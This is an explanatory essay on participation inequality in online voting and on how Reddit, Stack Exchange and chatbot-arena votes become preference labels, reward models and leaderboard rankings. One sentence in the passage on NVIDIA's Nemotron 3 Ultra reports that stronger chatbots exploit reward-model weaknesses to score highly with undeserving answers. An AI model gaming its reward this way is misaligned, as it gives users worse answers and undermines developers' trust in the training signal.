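# Participation inequality in community voting: whose values upvotes and chatbot-arena votes represent

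## Votes, voters and the people who stay silent

Participation inequality means that a small share of a community's members produces most of its activity. On sites with voting, most forum readers and chatbot users never vote, and a few voters cast most of the votes. For years this mattered mainly to the people who ran the sites, but it now also matters to AI developers, who train and rank chatbots on such votes and often call them "human preferences".

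One such preference began on a Reddit cooking forum, where someone was using tweezers to separate ten pounds of raspberries down to the individual seeds. One reply suggested Pectinex, an enzyme that cooks use to loosen the tissue of citrus fruit. Another said that raspberry juice makes a bright stain that fades within weeks. Readers voted on both. The exchange is now an entry in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky built from Reddit threads for training AI systems. The comment with the higher score is labeled as preferred, even if it leads by only one vote, provided that its lead isn't explained by having been posted earlier. The entry contains the two texts, their scores and their posting times, but not who voted or how many people read the thread without voting, so we can't tell from it whose preference the label represents.

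### What a vote is and what becomes of it

An upvote is a click of approval on a post or comment, and a downvote is a click of disapproval. Reddit's score for a comment is one plus the upvotes minus the downvotes. A comment with twelve upvotes and four downvotes therefore scores 9, the same as one with eight upvotes and no downvotes.

Chatbot arenas collect votes differently. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the arena run by the French government. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models side by side, and can continue the conversation for as long as they like before voting for the better answer. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. The person who asked the question therefore judges both answers together. On Reddit, the voters are mostly strangers to the person asking and vote on one comment at a time, and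 researchers assemble the comparisons afterwards. Some sites collect both the asker's judgement and other users' votes on one page. On the programming site Stack Overflow, the asker can mark one answer as accepted while everyone else votes, and *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) treats the two as separate prediction tasks with separate decision-makers.

Upvotes and arena votes both produce preference pairs. *Users as Annotators* (2025) writes each pair as (x, y₁, y₂, z), where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two responses, and z is a label for which response won. The notation has no symbol for the person who supplied the label.

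Developers use the pairs to train a reward model, which predicts which response people would prefer. They then have a chatbot write answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They use this indirect method because nobody can write a formula for what people value, and, as the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one.

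The tastes of whoever supplied the labels reach everybody who later uses the chatbot, and those tastes differ between groups. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared three collections of human judgements to see whether they reward a response for validating the user. Votes from Chatbot Arena, the largest arena (now called Arena), often did, as did the choices of paid crowdworkers in a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. In the third collection, Community Alignment, raters often marked the validating response down. The collections also differ in their tasks, so the difference in raters may not fully explain the contrast. Still, the result makes it hard to treat "human preference" as a single quantity that any crowd can measure.

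### The 90-9-1 rule

Will Hill, a researcher at Bell Communications Research, made the first close study of participation inequality in the early 1990s. His colleague Jakob Nielsen, a web-usability specialist, picked up the term from him and popularized it. In *Community is Dead; Long Live Mega-Collaboration*, Nielsen (1997) complained that a few users write nearly everything online, and that people with time to post all day are rarely the ones with the most insight. One remedy he proposed was to let readers vote on posts by clicking "good stuff" or "bozo", and to promote the posts that did well. But he argued that the ratings a reader sees should come from users who agree with that reader, because people could spam an average of everyone's ratings.

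Whittaker, Terveen, Hill and colleagues (1998) analysed more than 2 million messages on Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web. About 580,000 people had posted exactly once, and together they wrote 27% of the messages. The most active 3%, some 19,000 people, wrote 25%. On average, each of these frequent posters wrote roughly thirty times as many messages as a one-time poster.

Nielsen (2006) later proposed the famous version in *Participation Inequality*. In most online communities, 90% of users read and never contribute, 9% contribute a little, and 1% account for most of the contributions. These round numbers summarize a smooth curve with no natural break at 1% or 10%. When users are ranked from most to least active and their activity is plotted against rank on logarithmic axes, the points fall roughly on a straight line, as in a Zipf distribution. Nielsen's own examples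 also differ considerably from the rule. Wikipedia's active contributors were 0.2% of its American visitors, and the 1,000 most active users made about two-thirds of the edits.

The rule is about contributing content, and it is unclear where voting fits. Nielsen's figures count posts, edits and reviews, whereas *A lurking bias* (Vuorio and Horne, 2023) lists upvotes and likes among the activities of the 9%. Nielsen also pointed out that clicking a star rating on Netflix takes much less effort than writing a review. This is a reason to expect more voters than writers, but only measured voting rates can show how many more.

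For research on voting, a useful definition of "lurker" is someone who reads or uses a service without posting or voting. Most of the older research counts anyone who does not post as a lurker, even someone who votes every day.

The 90-9-1 description of posting is a rule of thumb that Kim and Noh (2026), in *Disproportionate Voices*, call "not rigorously tested". In the tests that exist, results vary more for the share of members who stay silent than for how much the most active few post. Nonnecke and Preece (2000), in *Lurker demographics*, subscribed to 109 email discussion lists for twelve weeks and counted the members who posted nothing. Their share ranged from 0 to 99%, averaging 46% on health-support lists and 82% on software-support lists. van Mierlo (2014), in *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks*, found that the top 1% of registered members wrote between 59% and 75%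 of the posts, depending on the forum. *Understanding the Engagement and Interaction of Superusers and Regular Users* reports that 60–70% of registered users in two British communities for people with lung conditions never posted. *Using a Facebook Forum to Cope With Narcolepsy After Pandemrix Vaccination* describes a group with broader participation. About 60% of its members had joined in at some point, but ten of them wrote 42% of the posts.

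| Community | Who is in the count | Never posted | Output of the most active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 109 email lists (Nonnecke and Preece) | subscribers | 56% on average | no figure |
| Four health forums (van Mierlo) | registered members | 81% | top 1% wrote 74% of posts |
| Narcolepsy group on Facebook | group members | 40% | top 1.3% wrote 42% of posts |
| Reddit, January 2015 (Vuorio and Horne) | people who commented | not visible | top 1% wrote 25% of comments |
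| Naver News, South Korea (Kim and Noh) | people who commented | not visible | top 10% wrote 50% of comments |

The percentages in the last column are shares of different groups, so they don't show that Reddit is far more equal than a health forum. Van Mierlo's 1% is a percentage of everyone who registered, most of whom never wrote anything, while Vuorio and Horne counted only people who had commented at least once. Suppose Reddit had nine silent readers for every commenter. The top 1% of all users would then be the same people as the top 10% of commenters, who wrote 68% of the comments. The top 1%'s share would therefore be 25% if only commenters were counted, but 68% if silent readers were included. Any figure for vote concentration should likewise be checked for whether it includes people who never voted.

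Nielsen thought that the vocal 1% "almost certainly differ" from the people who stay silent, though he offered no measurement. But some lurkers in Nonnecke and Preece's earlier interviews said they didn't post on busy lists because they knew someone else would post much the same opinion, so their silence was close to agreement. Studies of tone do find differences between heavy and light commenters, but not in a consistent direction. Vuorio and Horne found the less active commenters more negative in Reddit discussions of two heated subjects, while Kim and Noh found the most active commenters more hostile on Naver. These are differences in how people write, and neither study shows what anyone would have voted for. Because the differences run in both directions, it is risky to guess which way a silent group leans.

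### From a population to a dataset

The people a dataset is supposed to represent, its target population, can be lost at several stages before their views reach its labels. Only some of them use the platform, only some of those users hold an account, and only some account holders vote at least once. Those who do are the voter pool, and the dataset's makers keep only some of the votes they cast.

| Step | Who drops out | Name for the loss |
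|---|---|---|
| Target population to platform users | people who never visit the site | not on the platform |
| Platform users to account holders | people who read without signing up, where voting requires it | without an account |
| Account holders to voter pool | members who read and never vote | on it but silent |
| Voter pool to votes | nobody entirely, but occasional voters shrink to almost nothing beside heavy ones | voting rarely |
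| Votes to dataset | people whose votes the makers discard | filtered out |

The French arena is meant for a general, mainly French-speaking public, and it had drawn more than 300,000 visitors by February 2026. Who visits depends a good deal on which organisations send people there. Pix, a national platform for teaching and certifying digital skills, has put the arena into its AI course and expected more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026, five times the total number of visitors up to that February. Such an influx can change the make-up of a voter pool within a year, even if nobody's opinions change.

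The arena doesn't require an account, so it avoids that loss, but many visitors still don't vote. Those 300,000 visitors cast about 250,000 votes. Even if nobody voted twice, some 50,000 of them didn't vote, and since some people surely voted more than once, the number of non-voters must be higher. Nobody can say how much higher, because the site keeps only short-term session identifiers and cannot recognise a returning voter. Not requiring accounts lets more people take part, but it also makes it impossible to find out whether a few of them dominate the voting.

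Before publication, the team drops every conversation that fails an automated check for personal data, along with its votes. This removes about 5% of conversations. The filter is justified, but it is unlikely to affect all topics equally. A conversation about the user's own illness or a quarrel with a landlord is presumably more likely to fail than a request for help with chemistry homework.

Other dataset makers filter for quality, which also has side effects. The Stanford team left out posts with a score below 10 and comments with a score below 2, so Reddit voters influenced which questions got into the dataset as well as which answers won. *Users as Annotators* addresses a problem specific to unpaid voters, which is that a company can supervise annotators it has hired but cannot make its users pay attention. It proposes estimating each user's attentiveness from their past choices and training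 only on labels from the attentive ones. This should improve the labels, but it also removes careless voters from the sample, so the data doesn't include what they would have preferred if they had paid attention.

### Three claims that a vote total might support

These losses do no harm if the people who drop out like the same things as the people who remain, because the remaining votes then give the same answer as a full count would. How much a loss matters therefore depends on which of three different claims someone wants to support with the votes.

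The most modest claim a vote total can support is "these voters liked this." It assumes nothing about people who stayed silent, only that the votes were sincere and that a handful of people did not cast most of them. "This community likes this" also includes lurkers and occasional voters, so it holds only if their tastes resemble those of the people who vote a lot. "People like this" includes even those who have never opened the site.

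All three appear in the raspberry thread. The score describes only the people who voted. The dataset's description extends the result to a larger group, calling the winning comment "more preferred by Reddit users (collectively)". The dataset's name, Stanford Human Preferences, extends it to people in general, although its makers warn that the Reddit users in these forums are not representative of the broader population. Termignon and colleagues are also cautious about the French arena's ranking of models, calling it indicative because the voters select themselves.

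How broad a group the votes need to represent depends on how they are used. A cooking forum that sorts replies for its own readers needs to know what its community likes. A company that trains a general-purpose chatbot on the same votes assumes they reflect what people in general like, including people who have never heard of the forum.

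## How votes are turned into training labels and rankings

To train a model on forum votes, someone has to add up the votes into scores, turn pairs of scores into labels, and fit a formula or a neural network to the labels. Arena votes don't need the first step, because each visitor compares two answers directly. Every step simplifies the data and often discards information about the voters.

### From Reddit scores to pairs

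The 2022 Stanford dataset contains 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums). The team chose subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers where people ask questions and value replies for being helpful. Engineering, cooking and baking supply 42% of the pairs, while social science supplies less than 1%. A single busy thread can also contribute many pairs. The team collected up to 50 comments per post, which can form 1,225 pairs, though the selection rules leave far fewer.

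The main rule concerns timing. Take an invented question with three replies:

| Reply | Posted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9:00 | 40 |
| B | 11:00 | 60 |
| C | 12:00 | 25 |

B outscored A despite arriving two hours later, so this pair enters the dataset with B as the preferred reply. A and B both outscored C, but they had also been online for longer, and the team discards such pairs. Three replies therefore yield one label. (One line of the dataset's documentation states the rule backwards, but the explanation at the top and the time field in the data both agree with this version.)

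The team added the rule because early comments collect more votes by being visible for longer. Without it, a model would partly learn to favour whatever quick replies have in common, which is perhaps brevity.

But time online is only a rough measure of how many people saw a comment. B may have been posted just as the thread was drawing its largest crowd. Reddit also shows scores publicly, and the Stanford team warns that a high score attracts further upvotes. The rule doesn't guarantee that anyone compared the two replies, either. A reader who left at ten o'clock may have voted on A but never seen B, so the label "B preferred to A" can combine votes from two different groups of readers.

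The score also hides disagreement, since a reply that split its readers can end up with the same total as one that nobody minded.

Finally, the label is the same whether the winner leads by one point or twenty. The Stanford team suggested that leaving out narrow leads might work better. In a test on the cooking forum, it trained a model only on pairs in which the winner had at least twice the loser's score, with no more than five pairs per post. This model did better on test pairs with closer scores than one trained on more pairs. Across all 18 forums, the team's best model picked the winner in about 73% of unseen pairs. The team also warned that a model trained on one forum would do poorly on an unrelated one, so part of what a model learns must be specific to the forum's subject or its voters.

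### Adding the asker's verdict

Anthropic had already tried forum votes on a larger scale. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, built 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange, the family of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. They gave each answer this score:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest integer, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

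Answers with a negative vote count received a score of −1. From each question, the team then sampled two answers with different scores, skipping questions that had no such pair.

Because of the logarithm, each extra point requires roughly twice as many upvotes. Answers with 1, 3, 7 and 15 upvotes score 1, 2, 3 and 4. This keeps very popular answers from scoring far above the rest. But the asker's acceptance adds one point, so it is worth more upvotes as an answer becomes more popular, which people would be unlikely to choose as a principle of fairness. Accepting an answer with 7 upvotes raises its score from 3 to 4, as eight more upvotes would. Accepting an answer with 127 upvotes has the same effect as 128 more.

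The formula also combines the crowd's votes with the asker's acceptance, which Stack Exchange records separately. If the crowd preferred one answer and the asker accepted the other, the final label shows only which total was higher. A developer can't see the disagreement from the label, although it might have been a sign that the popular answer didn't solve the problem.

Askell and colleagues used a cruder method for Reddit, labelling the comment with more upvotes as the better one in each of 1.1 million pairs. They do not mention checking when the comments were posted. They chose the forums by hand, so whose votes counted depended on their own view of quality.

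They then split each comparison, "A is better than B", into two and trained the model to call A good rather than bad, and B bad rather than good. This discards the direct comparison, but after further training on 500 pairs from another dataset, models that had started from the split version were on average about five percentage points more accurate than those that had started from the original pairs. The team's explanation was that a detailed ranking learned from forum answers interferes with later training when the next dataset ranks things differently.

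The team trained the model first on forum votes, then on smaller datasets, such as pairs of summaries ranked by trained workers. The later training could override some of what the model had learned from forum users. It is hard to say how much of the forum voters' taste remained, because the team measured accuracy on the new tasks instead.

### Keeping the size of the lead

A later method tried to recover the margin that a win-or-lose label throws away. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, replaced the label with an estimated probability that the first response is preferable:

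target = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the votes for the two responses, and c is a positive number that the developer picks. It has the same effect as adding c imaginary votes for each response, which pull the estimate towards one half when there are few real votes. The table uses scores from a Stanford thread about halving the sugar in a cheesecake. Cho and colleagues set c to 1; the last column shows the result with c set to 10.

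| Scores | Plain label | Target with c = 1 | Target with c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 and 9 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 15 and 14 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 14 and 9 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The comments with 15 and 14 points express nearly the same opinion, since both writers cut the sugar so they can taste more than sweetness. A plain label trains a model to favor the 15-point comment over the 14-point one as strongly as it favors the 101-point comment over the 9-point one. The new target trains it to score the 15- and 14-point comments almost equally.

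Cho and colleagues tested the idea by changing direct preference optimization, a method that trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They had an AI judge compare each trained model with the same model before preference training. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the win rate on Stanford questions rose from 42% with plain labels to 52% with vote-based targets. For the smaller Pythia model, it rose from 52.9% to 53.4%, well within the margin of error. The vote margin seems worth keeping, but its benefit depends heavily on the model.

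The formula doesn't fit Reddit votes exactly, because it treats v₁ + v₂ as the number of people who each chose one of the two responses. Reddit users vote on each comment separately and can approve of both, and the Stanford figures are net scores, with downvotes already subtracted. The value 0.91 is therefore a sensible training target, but not an estimate of how many readers prefer the comment. The formula also gives more confident targets as votes accumulate, regardless of who cast them, so a hundred votes from a forum's most devoted members produce the same target as a hundred votes from a random sample of its readers.

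### Votes in a chatbot arena

On Arena, as on the French site, a visitor enters a prompt, compares answers from two unnamed models, votes, and then sees the models' names. The platform picks the two models, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) describe in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. The visitor can choose a winner, declare a tie, or click "both are bad".

Hiding the models' names prevents people from voting for a brand. It also gives them a reason to vote, since voting is voluntary and the site reveals the names to those who vote (*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, 2026). People curious about models therefore probably vote more often than people who only want an answer.

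Arena keeps a little more information about its voters than the Stanford dataset does. The public log that Chen and colleagues analysed covers about 1.8 million votes from April 2023 to August 2024. Each entry gives the two models, the vote, the time, the language of the prompt and a scrambled voter identifier derived from the visitor's network address. The identifier doesn't reliably pick out one person, because colleagues in one office may share an identifier and somebody who votes from home and from a phone may have two.

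Researchers differ in how they handle votes with no winner. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* counts a tie as half a win for each side and keeps "both are bad" as a separate outcome. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which released 6,858 Arena votes on AI-built websites, removed ties. It also kept only votes from people who had spent one to ten minutes trying out the sites, which excluded hasty and very thorough visitors.

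Dropping undecided votes can hide a real change in voters. Chen and colleagues followed fourteen pairs of models that were unchanged from 2023 to 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But in 2024, across all the unchanged pairs in the study, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. A dataset of only decisive votes would therefore show stable preferences but not people's steadily growing dissatisfaction with both answers.

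### From arena votes to a ranking

To rank models, Arena needs to combine votes on many different pairs. A simple win rate would be unfair, since some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) set out in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Each model i has a positive strength πᵢ, and the chance that it beats model j is

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

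The same formula can be written with the logarithms of the strengths, sᵢ = ln πᵢ, so that only the difference matters:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

Suppose A wins 300 of its 400 decisive votes against B. The best-fitting strengths are in the ratio 3 to 1, a difference of about 1.1 on the logarithmic scale. If B wins 200 of 300 votes against C, their ratio is 2 to 1. A is therefore six times as strong as C, and the formula predicts that A would win 6/7 of their contests, or 86%, even if no visitor has compared the two. With more models, and results that no set of strengths fits exactly, a computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

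Traditional reward models also use this formula, but they apply it to individual answers. A neural network reads an answer and outputs its strength, and training adjusts the network until preferred answers get higher strengths than the alternatives. With a plain label of 1, widening the difference in strength between two answers always improves the fit. With Cho and colleagues' target of 0.91, the fit is best when the difference is about 2.3. For the nearly tied sugar comments, it is best at about 0.06.

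In this form the model has no term for the voter. If A beats B 75% of the time, the strengths come out the same whether every voter chooses A three times out of four or three-quarters of voters always choose A and the rest always choose B. Each vote counts equally, so a person who votes a hundred times has a hundred times the weight of someone who votes once.

The calculation also assumes that conditions stay constant, but Arena's have changed. Singh and colleagues found that Russian prompts grew from 1% of Arena's total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model withdrawn early keeps a score based on votes from users who asked different questions, often in different languages. Arena had almost stopped collecting new votes on 205 of 243 public models, though it officially listed 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, withdrawing one model halfway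 through changed the final ranking.

### Unequal access to arena data

Besides a rank, a company that serves its Arena model from its own computers receives every prompt that visitors send to that model. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data involving that model. Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the data from its share of the contests. They put OpenAI's share at 20.4%, Google's at 19.2%, and the combined share of 83 models with freely downloadable weights at 29.7%.

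Large companies could also enter several private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. To find out how much luck could contribute to a score, Singh's team submitted two identical copies of one of its own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored between them. The difference was within the statistical uncertainty, so a developer allowed to pick the higher score can get a better rank without improving the model.

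To measure how useful Arena data is for training, the team then trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the proportion of Arena data in the mix. An AI judge compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult prompts from Arena.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena prompts | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
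| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge slightly declined, so the models had adapted specifically to Arena. This doesn't show that votes were responsible, because they learned by imitating example answers, without a reward model. Much of the benefit may have come from exposure to the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

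Singh and several co-authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study when they suspected that Arena was showing their model too rarely. Their interpretation therefore warrants some caution. But the training experiment doesn't depend on their motives, and it suggests that a developer with a lot of Arena data can adapt its product to the people who happen to vote there.

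### What developers train on in 2025 and 2026

Smaller developers get arena votes from public releases. A 2025 release contains roughly 140,000 comparisons among 52 models, according to *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026). NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), lists three sources of data for the reward model: a "commercially-friendly" subset of these votes, a collection of human judgements called HelpSteer3, and synthetic safety examples. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the same mixture.

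The reward model in these projects is a language model that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, scores each for helpfulness, and then ranks them. NVIDIA prefers this design because recent studies found that it performs better on unfamiliar material than a Bradley–Terry reward model. Training still rewards the model for predicting which answer people chose. The written reasoning may make its rankings look more principled than a bare score, but the model learned how to rank answers from the choices of the same voters and annotators.

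Forum votes have had a larger revival at Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, first compared sources by training a model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites and testing how well it predicted other people's judgements. On votes from Chatbot Arena, where guessing would be right half the time, the results were:

| Trained on votes from | Correct predictions of Arena votes |
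|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% |
| Quora | 60.2% |
| Reddit | 55.1% |

A model trained on Reddit votes predicted Arena visitors' choices barely better than chance. The model trained on Stack Exchange votes did best, slightly ahead of an established reward model that scored 60.2%. A model trained only on votes from Stack Exchange's mathematics board did just as well, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that general preferences carry over between subjects. They do carry over to some extent, but even the Stack Exchange models got more than a third of their predictions wrong.

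The team then trained on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. More data made the model better at spotting factual errors and irrelevant answers, and the largest version also improved on mathematics and code. The model didn't get better at predicting the choices of Arena visitors, trained annotators or GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suspect that style is part of the reason, because the model relied less on length and formatting as training went on, and these still sway many Arena votes. But more training didn't help even after they corrected for style. Beyond a certain point, then, more votes from one community may add little information about what another community likes.

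Even so, the Qwen team found the forum votes useful. It trained a reward model first on the votes and then on its own preference data, and used the result to train a chatbot. This chatbot scored 64.5 on an internal coding test and 71.4 on open-ended questions, compared with 56.6 and 70.3 for a chatbot whose reward model was not trained on the votes.

Much of the training signal that once came from reward models now comes from other sources. A program can check a mathematical answer or run a piece of code without anyone voting on it. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), such automatically checked tasks form the main stage of reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model tries things and receives rewards. Human feedback comes later, to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with users. By November 2026, *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026)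 was already describing training on checkable tasks, or on tasks graded against written criteria, as a standard stage. The tasks in that study came from experts at Surge AI, a data company. Such training still depends on the judgement of the people who write the tasks and decide what counts as success.

For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA divided the work further by training separate "teacher" models for different skills and then having one model learn from all of them. The software teacher is rewarded when its code passes hidden tests. For instruction following, either a program or an AI judge checks the result. The chat teacher depends on a reward model, and NVIDIA reports that stronger chatbots increasingly exploit the reward model's weaknesses to earn high scores for undeserving answers. NVIDIA kept this arrangement for chat in its next model, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*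 (2026) mentions newly collected preference data.

Other developers may rely on votes more or less than NVIDIA and Qwen do. But both of these developers have shifted preference data away from questions with checkable answers, where it matters little who votes, and toward qualities such as tone, length and helpfulness. Wang and colleagues consider reward models indispensable for these qualities because nobody can write accurate rules for them. People are also most likely to disagree about these qualities, so who votes may now matter more, even though votes make up a smaller part of training.

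The older forum datasets are still used mainly in research. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains and tests on four of the Stanford forums, covering academia, baking, engineering and philosophy. Researchers also use upvotes to grade reward models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses several collections of human judgements as tests. In one, LitBench, the correct answer is whichever text received more upvotes.

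## Measuring how few people cast most of the votes

To measure how concentrated votes are, a researcher needs records that link each vote to a voter, even if only through a scrambled identifier. Sites rarely release such records. The most complete set for Reddit dates from 2009, when the site was a small fraction of its present size. Newer data cover only some voters or don't link a person's votes across visits.

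### Four measurements

The simplest measurement is the share of visitors who vote, but it depends on the period measured. According to Reddit's *Q2 2026 Letter to Shareholders* (2026), the site averaged 130.3 million visitors a day and 514.6 million a week. A longer period includes more people who arrived once from a search engine and had little occasion to vote, so daily and monthly voting rates aren't comparable.

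The share of voters who voted only once describes the least active voters. Vote concentration is usually measured by the share of votes cast by the most active 10% of voters, but this figure doesn't show how votes are divided within that group. If ten voters out of a hundred cast 80% of the votes, each may have cast 8%, or one may have cast nearly all of that 80%.

The effective number of voters takes the whole distribution into account:

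effective number = 1 / Σp²

Here p is one voter's share of all votes, and Σ means adding up the squares of these shares over all voters. Suppose four people cast ten votes, one of them casting seven and the others one each. Their shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the squares add up to 0.52. The effective number of voters is 1 divided by 0.52, or about 1.9, so the votes are about as concentrated as if two people had each cast half of them. If all four had voted equally often, the squares would add up to 0.25 and the effective number would be 4.

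The formula for the effective number of voters comes from sampling statistics. If each person's votes all reflect one fixed taste, the pooled result has as much random error as a poll of that many people with one vote each. Real voters' tastes are less fixed, and another vote from the same person on a new subject adds information, so the effective number is a conservative estimate.

### A month of votes on Reddit

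Richard Mills obtained every vote that Reddit users cast on links in March 2009. A "link" is a post, which may lead to another website or ask other users a question. In *“Social News” web-sites with democratic interfaces*, Mills (2009) counted 3,446,522 valid votes from 102,232 accounts. Reddit told him that the site had 5,664,590 unique visitors that month, so about 1.8% of visitors voted.

Both numbers in that fraction are rough. Reddit identified visitors by network address, which is as unreliable a way to identify individual people here as in Arena's log. The number of voters is too high because Reddit automatically registers an upvote from anyone who submits a link. Excluding the 37,434 accounts that did nothing except submit links lowers the voting rate to 1.1%.

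The automatic votes have an even larger effect on the count of one-time voters. A third of the accounts, 33,589, registered a single vote. But 26,190 of these had submitted one link and done nothing else, perhaps to promote a website, so their only vote was the automatic one. Only 7,399 had voted on someone else's link, once that month. Most of Reddit's one-time voters were therefore advertising or sharing something of their own, rather than reading and hesitating to vote.

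At the other end, 171 users registered more than 1,000 votes each, 872 more than 500, and 7,757 more than 100. These counts give a lower bound on concentration. The 171 users cast at least 1,001 votes each, the next 701 at least 501 each, and the remaining 6,885 at least 101 each, for a total of at least 1.22 million or so. Therefore, 7.6% of the voters cast at least 35% of the votes. The same arithmetic works for any site that publishes how many users passed each vote threshold but not what share of the votes they cast.

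Here the true figure is about twice the lower bound. Mills also published the share of votes for each level of activity, leaving out a few hundred accounts:

| Votes registered in March 2009 | Voters | Share of voters | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33,217 | 33% | 1% |
| 2 to 10 | 34,528 | 34% | 5% |
| 11 to 50 | 20,394 | 20% | 14% |
| 51 to 100 | 5,920 | 6% | 12% |
| 101 to 500 | 6,819 | 7% | 42% |
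| more than 500 | 867 | 1% | 26% |

Users with more than 100 votes cast 68% of the total. Those with more than 200, who were 3.7% of the voters, cast just over half. (Mills gives 2.8% in his text, but that counts only voters with 201 to 500 votes.) He doesn't report the top 10% separately, but the cut-off falls among users with 51 to 100 votes, so the most active tenth cast between 73% and 75% of the votes.

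The effective number of voters is harder to estimate, because it depends on how evenly votes were spread among the 867 heaviest users. If those users voted as equally as the published counts allow, the effective number is about 6,500, meaning that more than 100,000 accounts carried about as much weight as 6,500 people voting equally often. If a handful of the heaviest users cast most of the group's votes, the effective number could be as low as 1,200.

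Removing the single most active voter would raise the upper end of this range from 6,500 to about 9,200. That user cast 23,776 votes in March, or 767 a day. Of these, 95% were negative, making up nearly 3% of all the downvotes on the site. The effective number is very sensitive to extreme voters because it squares each voter's share. The top 10%'s share would hardly change without this user, so it is best to read the two measures together.

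Mills thinks this user had taken on the job of pushing down unworthy content. Of the 30 most active voters, 12 cast more downvotes than upvotes, although upvotes made up 76% of all votes on the site. Counting upvotes and downvotes together can therefore hide a difference in who casts them. A developer who uses low-scoring comments as examples of bad answers may be relying on a smaller and less typical group of voters than a developer who uses only high-scoring comments.

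Heavy voters can be useful, because somebody has to look through new submissions before the rest of the site can see the good ones, and most visitors won't. Nearly half of the links that Reddit accepted in March 2009 never got a vote beyond the automatic one. Mills sorted users into 58 groups by their behaviour. In seven groups, members typically voted on links that had fewer than ten votes, and in six of those seven, the typical account was among the oldest 40%. Long-standing users seemed to be doing much of the early sorting, perhaps because they knew that early votes matter most.

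### Votes that Reddit threw out

The 3.4 million votes are those that passed Reddit's anti-cheating filter. Mills had first received a table of 4,336,406 votes, so Reddit had rejected 889,884 of them, about 20%. The filter also cancelled all the votes on 17,808 links, 5% of those submitted.

People had good reason to cheat. By one estimate that Mills cites, a link on Reddit's front page brought about 75,000 visitors to the linked website. Some businesses offered to get links there for money. The account with 23,776 votes had passed Reddit's filter, but Reddit kept the filter secret so that cheaters couldn't work around it. Mills therefore couldn't check whether the rejected votes were fraudulent, or how many fraudulent votes had got through.

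Any published concentration figure describes only the votes a site chose to count, so the filter also affects the measurements. Nobody outside Reddit could determine in which direction. If cheats used thousands of throwaway accounts with one vote each, removing those accounts made the remaining votes look more concentrated. If they used a few very busy accounts, removing them made the votes look more evenly spread.

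### Where concentration does damage

A Reddit account can vote only once on a given post, so even the busiest voter cast only one of the 5,997 votes on the month's most popular link. Heavy voters instead gain influence by voting in many threads, so a dataset built from thousands of threads records the same people's tastes repeatedly.

Frequent voters matter more in quiet threads. The average link in Mills's data got fewer than ten votes. The Stanford dataset accepts comments with a score of 2, which takes only one reader's upvote. If the competing comment is close behind, a single person can determine the label. Mills had no data on comment votes, so it is unknown whether a few people dominate them to the same degree.

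For the site as a whole, random sampling error is a minor problem. National opinion polls often question about a thousand people. With an effective number of 1,200, the usual margin of error on a fifty-fifty question would be three percentage points, and with 6,500 it would be little more than one. But pollsters try to pick respondents at random, whereas heavy voters choose to take part. If their tastes differ from other readers', collecting another million votes from them would measure their own tastes more precisely without showing what readers as a whole prefer.

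A developer who trains on one specialist forum may be learning from a few dozen people, even if the whole site has many votes. The March 2009 votes were spread over 2,184 subreddits, a third of which received only one link that month.

### Users who made their votes public

Reddit doesn't normally reveal who voted for what, but users can choose to publish their voting histories. *Cura* (He, Gordon and colleagues, 2023) used such histories to train a system that predicts which posts a chosen group of members would upvote. The data contained 1,966,122 votes on 518,798 posts from 18 subreddits about politics, jokes, science, gender and sexuality, and teenage life. The most active 10% of users cast 86% of these votes.

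That share also limits the effective number of voters. If ten of 100 voters split 86% of the votes equally and the other ninety split the rest equally, the formula gives about 13. Any inequality within the two groups would lower the result, so the effective number in this sample was at most about 13% of the number of voters.

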